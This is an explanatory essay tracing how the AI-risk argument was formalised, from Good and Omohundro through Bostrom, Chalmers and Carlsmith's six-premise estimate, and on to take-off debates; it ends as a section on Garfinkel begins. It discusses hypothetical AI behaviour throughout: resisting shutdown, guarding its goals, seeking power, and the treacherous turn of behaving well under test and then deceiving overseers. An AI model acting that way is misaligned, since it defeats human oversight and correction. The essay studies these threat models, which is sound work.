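# How arguments with skeptics reshaped the formal case for AI risk

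## What was the informal case for AI risk, and who doubted it?

The case for AI risk is the argument that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently take control of the future from humanity. Its proponents consider that outcome an existential catastrophe, an event, such as extinction, that destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically and permanently reduces it. A fairly small number of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers developed the argument from the 1950s onward, in essays, conference papers and finally an influential book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

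Most early authors argued for AI risk in ordinary prose, and a reader could be unconvinced without knowing which step they doubted. Later authors, often in reply to skeptics, rewrote the argument as a list of premises that people can dispute and assign probabilities to one at a time. A skeptic here is anyone who disputes a premise or the conclusion, including people who work on AI safety.

### From Good to Omohundro

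The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He reasoned that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought this might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

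Good's better-known version dates from 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this process an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often omit the condition at the end of that sentence, which Gizmodo prints in full, that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

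Good did not explain why a machine might fail to be docile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main writer at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), spent much of the 2000s on that question. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, started from Good's intelligence explosion, and the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about how sudden it would be. In his essays, Yudkowsky warned against imagining that machine minds would be like human ones. One of his examples, which Bostrom (2012) repeats in *The Superintelligent Will*, is the old science-fiction magazine covers that show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the observer's mind. A giant insect would not be attracted to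 her, and a machine need not care about anything that evolved creatures care about.

A machine's goals could be alien without being dangerous. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even harmless-looking goals would lead to harmful behaviour. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

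Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, starts from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel and ending no better off by its own preferences. A theorem of economics implies that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would therefore remove its own inconsistencies. His example was a chess robot. It would guard its utility function (the ranking of outcomes that defines its goal), because a future version with a different goal would play less chess. It would also resist being shut down, since it can't play chess without power, and gather resources, since more of them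 would let it play more chess. Omohundro allowed exceptions, including one he credited to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, in which an agent in a conflict might deliberately change its utility function to make a threat of retaliation credible.

### How Bostrom joined the pieces

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom turned these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition lets him grant a philosopher's objection that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. The thesis concerns what is possible,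 and he added in a footnote that it does not make any particular goal easy to install.

His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: preserving oneself, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own intelligence, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. This is Omohundro's idea with narrower wording. Bostrom dropped the word "drive" because it suggested a psychological urge, and he wrote of "many intelligent agents" where Omohundro had written of almost all systems. He also applied the argument for unlimited resource acquisition mainly to a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He conceded that the reasons become complicated among competitors of similar strength, in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

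Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other respects large enough to let it dominate the whole world. It might gain this lead because an intelligence explosion could carry it far past every competitor. Orthogonality means that we can't assume its final goal would be benevolent. Instrumental convergence means that it would probably want unlimited resources whatever its goal, and humans are made of usable matter and depend on the resources around them. A machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could then have the power and the motive to do things that end human life, without being hostile to people. In the book's preface, Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

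An obvious reply is to test the system in a confined setting before releasing it. Bostrom argued that this could fail because of what he called the treacherous turn. A weak AI with bad goals has the same reason to behave well under test as one with good goals, because good behaviour gets it released. It reveals its goals only once humans can no longer stop it. The turn can also happen without deception, because a system might behave well for years and then find a harmful way to achieve the goal it always had.

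The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), found the reply plausible but thought it had troubling implications. If it is right, no number of good test results could rule out catastrophe, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding. Danaher expected someone with Bostrom's outlook to lower the probability of a treacherous turn as favourable evidence accumulated, but he did not find this qualification in the chapter. The complaint is fair, though the deceptive version undermines test results only for a system that can model its testers and plan around them, so tests of weaker systems can still be informative.

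Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points "are probably wrong", and he did not claim that a breakthrough was near. But he thought the usual alternative, ignoring the prospect of superintelligence for the time being, was substantially worse.

### What numbering the premises does

Logicians separate two ways in which an argument can be good. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and the premises are in fact true. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, boiled the chess example down to a single conditional, and recalled audience members at early talks standing up, red in the face, to object to it. Written as premises, the reasoning looks like this:

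1. A chess robot takes any action open to it that lets it play more chess.
2. Resisting shutdown is an action open to it that lets it play more chess.
3. So the chess robot resists shutdown.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third, but whether those two lines are true depends on the robot. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objected that a chess program cannot leave its search space, the moves and positions that it examines. This amounts to denying line 2, and the objection is right about ordinary chess software, because none of the program's options affects the power switch. Omohundro, however, had defined an intelligent system as one that pursues its goal by acting in the world. The two sides disagree about which machines line 2 describes,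 which is easy to miss in a heated argument about whether chess computers are dangerous.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave this as a reason for working with premises at all: they show what an opponent has to deny, and one can then assess the cost of denying it. His was an early premise-form version of Good's argument. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

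1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. He also argued that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain. He based the second premise on the idea that engineers can usually improve a method that works, such as a learning algorithm.

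The third contains Good's explosion, and Chalmers identified its weak point as the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis. For example, if every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

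A defeater, in his usage, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems: a nuclear war, a ban, a simple lack of interest. Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the likeliest reason for an explosion not to happen. When he raised the matter at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent such research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. The device has a price. Someone who expects governments to forbid superintelligence can accept every line of the argument, so a large part of the practical disagreement sits in a subordinate clause. (Joe Carlsmith's later version, with six premises, makes the incentive to build such systems a premise in its own right.)

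The conclusion of Chalmers's numbered argument is also only that superintelligence will exist. He discussed its dangers at length in prose, outside that argument. He leaned towards Hume's view that high intelligence need not bring good values, over Kant's, but said he could not be certain.

Readers had to supply the premises of the overall argument from superintelligence to catastrophe themselves. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, still found that its structure was "rarely, if ever" explicit. The reconstructions share most of their parts but reach different conclusions. Danaher concludes that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and reason to cause extinction. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, concludes that catastrophe is a *plausible default outcome*. Vold and Harris conclude that it is *possible to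 build* systems that pose an existential threat.

The objection about testing has different force depending on whether the argument concludes that catastrophe could happen or that it is likely. Danaher remarked that the objection contradicts none of the argument's premises, yet he treated it as a reason to reject the conclusion. If an argument is valid, anyone who rejects its conclusion must also reject at least one of its premises. Safety testing is compatible with the conclusion that catastrophe could happen. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, the argument needs the further premise that testing and other precautions will fail, which Bostrom supports with the treacherous turn.

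### Who the skeptics were, and when an objection counts

Critics who do not work on AI risk have tended to attack the foundations of the case for it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could reproduce human thought, and the philosopher John Searle argued that a machine that reproduced human behaviour might still lack a mind. Chalmers answered Searle by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, speculated in 2015 that exponentially growing complexity might limit every form of intelligence. Vold and Harris present this as an objection to the intelligence explosion.

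Critics within the field think the subject deserves serious work but reject particular steps in the argument. For instance, Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that engineers can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence*. Such critics usually know the argument well enough to identify the step they reject. Forecasters, by contrast, are asked by researchers for a probability, and a low one counts as doubt even if the forecaster gives no objection. Researchers can learn little from it about where an argument fails unless the forecaster has separate premises to judge.

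An objection is productive if, after someone raised it, a published version of the case dropped, weakened, split or added a premise, or someone ran a test relevant to the objection. It does not have to be correct, and it can come from either side. Shulman's point about threats qualifies because Omohundro's claim that systems preserve their utility functions gained an exception credited to Shulman. A 2009 complaint on the blog Rationally Speaking is a borderline case. The blogger had heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and protested that he refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper defines all three before stating a premise, which made the premises easier to dispute but did not change their number or strength. The order of events also does not prove that the blog post prompted the definitions.

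That last difficulty is general, because AI itself was changing over the same years. Omohundro said in 2008 that his argument applied equally to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. Chalmers still discussed writing a machine's values directly into its program, and noted that designers do not directly control how a learning system turns out. By 2024 Bales and colleagues were explaining bad goals mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and pointing out that machine learning no longer relied on many of the methods Dreyfus attacked. A premise about goals might have changed in that period because a critic found a flaw in it, or because engineers had stopped building the kind of machine it described. The best evidence that a critic prompted the change is an author's own acknowledgement, like Omohundro's credit to Shulman. Without one, a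 change that answers a specific objection and does not stem from new technology is weaker evidence of the critic's influence.

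## What does the case look like with every premise written down?

Chalmers and Bostrom had described the steps from advanced AI to catastrophe in prose. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the steps out as premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a credence, his subjective probability that it is true, and multiplied the six to get about 5 per cent. He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

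Carlsmith thought the existing analysis most similar to his own was probably Richard Ngo's 2020 *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). He drew on it in discussing human feedback and general-purpose systems, and cited it for the "second species argument", a relative of Bostrom's comparison with gorillas. The argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith found this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. His six premises do not depend on the analogy.

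### Which systems the argument covers

The premises are about what Carlsmith called APS systems, after three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that, when done very well, bring real power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system does not have to match people at everything, and it can consist of many smaller programs working together.

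Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. Carlsmith had in mind the kind of thinking a person does when planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, qualifies. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a language model that merely writes a business plan on request, because the language model does not choose its words to promote an objective of its own.

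A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to show what it would gain from getting and keeping power over people and the world. Such a planner could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

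The last property, strategic awareness, helps with the earlier dispute over Omohundro's chess robot. In Carlsmith's terms, an ordinary chess program is a planner without strategic awareness, so the Utrecht objection about its search space does not apply to his argument. But he then has to show that people will want to build planners with strategic awareness.

He set the bar for advanced capability low on purpose, because he wanted a condition that a dangerous system has to meet. He warned that some systems could meet it without posing much of a threat, even in large numbers. A reader who pictures a superintelligence while assigning probabilities is judging a different argument.

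### Six premises and a multiplication

Carlsmith called behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it comes from problems with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. He compared misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to one giving a bad presentation.

Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagined a program that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of them. People might suffer, but the program makes no attempt to gain influence or to stop engineers from correcting it. He therefore wrote his premises about systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gave the six premises convenient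 labels. In plain words, Carlsmith's claims about the period up to 2070 are:

1. Possibility: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
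4. Power-Seeking: some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together they will do more than about $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each credence is conditional, which means that Carlsmith judged each premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. His 40 per cent for Disempowerment is not his probability that AI will disempower humanity. It is his probability that AI will do so in a world where misaligned systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying conditional probabilities in order gives the probability that all the premises are true together:

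65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

| Premise | Credence if the earlier premises are true | Chance that the chain holds this far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The right-hand column shows where Carlsmith thought the argument was likely to fail. He gave a 35 per cent chance that nobody can build APS systems in time, and his figures imply another 31 per cent chance that people can build them and want to, but safe ones are not much harder to make. A more worried reader who raised Alignment Difficulty to 100 per cent and kept the other five figures would arrive at almost 13 per cent, while raising only Catastrophe to 100 per cent would barely change the result.

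Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims. This makes it easier for a critic to discuss one premise at a time, but multiplying credences in the unconditional versions would count the same doubts more than once. In this chain, Carlsmith's unconditional probability for a trillion dollars of damage is 13.5 per cent, which already reflects his doubts about the earlier premises. Multiplying it by the earlier credences would count those doubts twice.

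### The reasons for each figure

Carlsmith said little about Possibility. He based his 65 per cent mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. One of those investigations, a model by Ajeya Cotra, estimated a chance of more than 65 per cent that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive by 2070. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave inconsistent answers. They put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 at more than 30 or more than 50 per cent, depending on the question, but the chance that all labour would be automated by the same year at only 3 or 10 per cent. Carlsmith told readers with other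 forecasts to substitute their own.

He gave Incentives 80 per cent, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are useful. Anyone who runs a company or a research programme has to choose actions by their likely results, often with little chance to learn by trial and error. He put less weight on the possibility that training a planner might be the cheapest way to automate a task, or that planning might develop by accident in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text. He counts both as "incentives". If people will pay for tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, there are incentives in his sense to build flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

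Most of the other 20 per cent covers the possibility that specialised systems do the work instead. Carlsmith thought people had a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine would need for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, might have been expected to need a broad grasp of what is going on, but the cars of 2021 had little. He also pointed out that specialised parts can combine to form a planner. A company might automate its chief executive's job with one program that generates plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings and a third that predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical. Together, the programs would pursue lawful profit, although none of them does so alone.

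Strong incentives do not mean that anyone will deploy the systems. Chalmers had covered the possibility of a ban with his proviso about defeaters. In Carlsmith's argument, someone who expects a ban can accept the first two premises, but has to express their disagreement as a low credence in Power-Seeking, which is about deployed systems.

Carlsmith gave Alignment Difficulty 40 per cent. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would avoid seeking power in every physically possible situation, because developers select systems by their measured performance without directly controlling, or deeply understanding, the objectives that result. But the premise only concerns situations that the system will actually meet, and he found the difficulty there much harder to judge. Developers can limit a system's abilities and monitor its work, and he thought that training it strongly against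 visible power-seeking might help a great deal.

He was also unsure about the comparison in the premise. If household robots keep killing people's cats, few people will buy them, so the systems to worry about are those that perform well in tests and misbehave later. A system could pass those tests by deceiving the testers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Carlsmith called this "a fairly specific behavior", since the system has to care about being deployed, stand to gain enough from it and escape detection by people looking for deception. Developers might also overestimate their ability to control a very profitable system.

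Once those three premises hold, unsafe but tempting systems are within reach. Carlsmith gave Power-Seeking 65 per cent because he expected the less responsible developers to use such systems and put pressure on the rest. He expected warning shots first, in which weaker systems visibly seek power in misaligned ways but can still be corrected, so the premise requires people to have responded to them inadequately. The systems might also be too limited to do a trillion dollars of damage, the premise's threshold. By his figures, that is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of an estimate he cites for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

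Carlsmith gave Disempowerment 40 per cent. The permanent loss of power by almost everyone is a far greater harm than the damage from six hurricanes, and he thought frightening failures of AI could lead to product recalls, new laws or even global bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. But a world that has reached this point has already failed to stop the damage at every earlier stage, and he thought things there would be "looking dire".

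Carlsmith gave Catastrophe 95 per cent and admitted that he had not thought about it very much. The premise could fail if AI systems that took over created a good future anyway. *Superintelligence* relied heavily on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which appears here in a footnote. Carlsmith observed, crediting Chalmers, that high intelligence could be compatible in principle with any goal and still tend to come with certain goals in practice. He didn't think this likely enough to be comforting. He also didn't claim that humans have a right to stay in charge for ever. He wrote that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly.

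### How firmly he held the result

When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. Much of the range's width comes from multiplying six premises. Six at 46 per cent each give about 1 per cent, and six at 86 per cent each give about 40, so two people who differ moderately on every premise can reach very different results. Two people can also reach similar results, as when Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own numbers into the argument before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent. He then thought the figure should be nearer 4, he reported in the Alignment Newsletter.

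The 5 per cent is also a lower bound, even for this type of catastrophe. It omits cases in which a power-seeking system escapes from a laboratory without anyone deploying it, or in which someone builds one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI for bad ends. He listed several biases that can arise when people multiply the probabilities of premises, and restated the argument in an appendix as a partial check on them.

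He also factored two general doubts into his figures, though only "hazily". The whole story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and he thought stories of this type are usually wrong. And he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were already worried about AI. The first doubt is a reason for a lower estimate, and the second probably is too, since a group of worried people is more likely to overlook objections than dangers. The second is also a reason to trust the estimate less.

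### What earlier objections changed

Carlsmith wrote that he aimed to incorporate and respond to objections that critics had raised since the early work on AI risk. He named six examples: a 2018 essay by Shah; a 2018 book by the psychologist Steven Pinker; Drexler's 2019 report; a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun; a 2019 paper by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues; and a 2020 interview with the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. In his footnotes, he connects some of these critics to particular choices, but for others the connection is only probable.

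| Choice in Carlsmith's report | Critic | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| A planner need not contain an explicit "objective function" | Hubinger and colleagues | Carlsmith says he is responding to their definition |
| Systems that are not planners can together form a planner | Drexler | Carlsmith says he is responding to Drexler's contrasts |
| The economy might largely do without APS systems | Garfinkel | Carlsmith took most of the reasons from an unpublished document by Garfinkel |
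| AI would seek power because power is useful, whatever the origin of human ambition | Pinker; Zador and LeCun | Carlsmith cites them for the objection he answers |
| No reliance on utility maximisation | Probably Shah | Shah's essay is on the general list, but Carlsmith credits nobody with this choice |
| No assumption of a fast take-off | Possibly Garfinkel | Carlsmith quotes Garfinkel on gradual progress, but credits nobody with this choice |

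Carlsmith avoided assuming that AI systems maximise utility, the step from which Omohundro had derived his drives. He required only that a system plan enough like a human for people to predict its behaviour from its objectives. Showing that real AI systems are not utility maximisers would therefore refute a premise of Omohundro's argument but none of Carlsmith's. This change closely matches the title of Shah's essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which is the main reason to suspect that the essay influenced it.

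The transition from moderately advanced AI to much more powerful AI is usually called take-off. Carlsmith thought serious risks could arise even if take-off was slow, followed past trends and left many developers at a similar level. So his argument did not require what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. The Disempowerment premise can come true through many misaligned systems that compete with one another, as long as humans end up without power.

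Pinker, Zador and LeCun suggested that humans seek power because of their evolutionary history, which machines do not share. Their objection changed the case little. Carlsmith replied that the argument never depended on machines resembling humans, because power helps with almost any objective, and Omohundro could have given the same answer in 2008. In response to a stronger version of the objection, Carlsmith conceded that human evolution involved no effort to prevent power-seeking, and that developers who make that effort might find it fairly easy. This possibility is partly why he puts Alignment Difficulty at 40 per cent and not higher.

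Garfinkel's influence is the easiest to trace. Carlsmith thanked him or credited him with an example in more than a dozen footnotes. Carlsmith also used Garfinkel's reasons why an automated economy might not need APS systems as grounds for doubting Incentives. Writing out the premises let Carlsmith accept an objection as partly right and lower a probability, an option earlier authors had lacked. This makes the argument's weak points clearer, but it also makes the argument harder to defeat, since an objection that would have seriously damaged the claim that catastrophe was the default outcome might lower a credence by only a few percentage points.

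Garfinkel, Ngo and the blogger Tom Adamczewski had each suggested, in 2018 or 2019, that the reasons people gave for worrying about AI had shifted over time. Carlsmith saw some of this, but thought the basic idea had stayed fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reason to disempower people. Judging by the text, he was right about the basic idea, but the reasons offered for it had changed. Critics caused only part of that change, since Carlsmith said he was also updating the argument to reflect the new prominence of machine learning.

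### The later versions

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen since April 2021 and was now above 10 per cent. He did not say which premises had changed. Even if Possibility and Incentives were both certain, his original credences for the other four premises would give a product of only 9.9 per cent. Shorter timelines alone therefore cannot explain the change, unless he was also counting scenarios that fall outside the six premises. At least one of the later credences probably rose as well, and Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, at 40 per cent each, had the most room to rise.

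Carlsmith (2023) released a version less than half as long that March. In announcing it, he returned to an analogy he had found suggestive in 2021, comparing AI development to learning how to build a second advanced species. He gave no new credences for the separate premises in the announcement either. The philosophers Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), one of whom is a critic of the argument, later published the shorter version as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, which they edited.

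The premises that Thorstad takes from the chapter match the abstract of the 2021 report almost word for word. They keep the 2070 date and the definition of misaligned behaviour. But the abstract is looser than the numbered argument in the body of the report, and so are the chapter's premises as Thorstad gives them. They mention power-seeking in "high-impact ways" without the trillion-dollar threshold. More importantly, Alignment Difficulty is now about how hard it is to build *aligned* systems, whereas in the numbered argument it was about how hard it is to build systems that would not seek power.

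A reader could accept the looser premise because of faults like the grid program's, which count as misalignment but threaten nobody's control of the future. Power-Seeking then has to establish the whole step from bad objectives to the pursuit of power. Carlsmith supported that step with a version of instrumental convergence, which he called an empirical claim and listed among the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead. In the fuller wording, Alignment Difficulty already contains part of the step. Carlsmith gave 40 per cent for Alignment Difficulty and 65 per cent for Power-Seeking using that wording, and someone who accepts the shorter premises would have reason to raise the first figure and lower the second.

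## Does the case need a sudden jump in AI capability?

None of Carlsmith's six premises includes a claim about how quickly AI will improve. Bostrom's argument depends much more on speed, because several of its steps assume a discontinuity, a jump in capability much faster than past trends would predict. Critics were attacking that assumption years before his book came out.

### What the jump did in Bostrom's argument

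Tom Adamczewski examined *Superintelligence* while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. In a 2019 essay, he found that the book's argument relies in three places on a sudden jump in AI capability.

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate the world, a system has to be far ahead of every other AI as well as every human. If capability grows gradually, the second-best system will usually be close behind, and whoever runs it can use it to resist the best one.

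A jump also rules out trial and error. Engineers normally make a technology safe by watching early versions fail and fixing them. If AI goes from harmless to overwhelming in one step, they have no intermediate versions to learn from.

The jump also makes the treacherous turn more plausible. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that is meant to please its sponsor works out that it could do so by turning the sponsor into a grinning idiot, and hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Hiding a plan takes skill, and a reader commenting on Adamczewski's essay pointed out that without a jump, people would presumably come across weaker systems that tried to deceive them and failed.

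In Betz's reconstruction, the jump is part of the thesis, which is about what an intelligence explosion would lead to. Someone who expects gradual progress could agree that an explosion would probably end badly and still see little reason to worry.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson had questioned the jump six years before Bostrom's book, in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

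Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to build tools that help it build better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people improve computers. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and took over no industry. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that useful tools need, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI, or a small team of them, should do any better.

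Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He thought success depended on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

In his closing post, Hanson estimated that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario, which went from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, would have to grow by some twenty orders of magnitude, or roughly sixty doublings. That is one doubling every three hours, far faster than most AI researchers or growth economists would predict. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before developing nanotechnology, which would allow further gains. He saw no reason for returns to diminish at the human level, since human thinking has many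 visible flaws that a machine could correct. Hanson replied that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

Yudkowsky also said that his core argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of, and that the foom would still be local, meaning confined to one project. Their disagreement was therefore less about speed than about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else without being stopped. They debated this question in person in 2011, with a motion about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had.

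### A "slow" take-off that is still fast

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson. Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revived some of Hanson's arguments and added others. It also proposed testing for a slow take-off by whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

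In Christiano's "slow" take-off, world output doubles in four years, which means growing by about 19 per cent a year. That is about six times the more familiar rate of 3 per cent, at which doubling takes about 23 years, and it happens before growth speeds up further.

His main argument was that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an impact. Someone would therefore build the worse version first, and it would transform the world before the better one arrived. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

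Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a jump. Brains changed little between the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans and the first humans, yet humans can do far more than chimpanzees. He replied that evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. An AI at the "chimpanzee" stage would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

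Christiano held that a slow take-off means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky, commenting on the post in 2021, called this framing "disingenuous". The word "slow" has also caused confusion. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that it suggests a long wait, when Christiano meant a smooth path, which could well be quicker. Tom Davidson later modelled a smooth take-off, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the result to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but is still very steep. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

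If Christiano's argument is right, it removes the surprise from Bostrom's scenario and makes it harder for one system to get far ahead, but there may still be little time for trial and error. Christiano still gave a fast take-off about a one in three chance.

### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel became interested in AI by reading *Superintelligence* and then became one of its most careful critics. He was an AI governance researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute and thought AI safety work deserved more support, but he objected to the quality of the published arguments.

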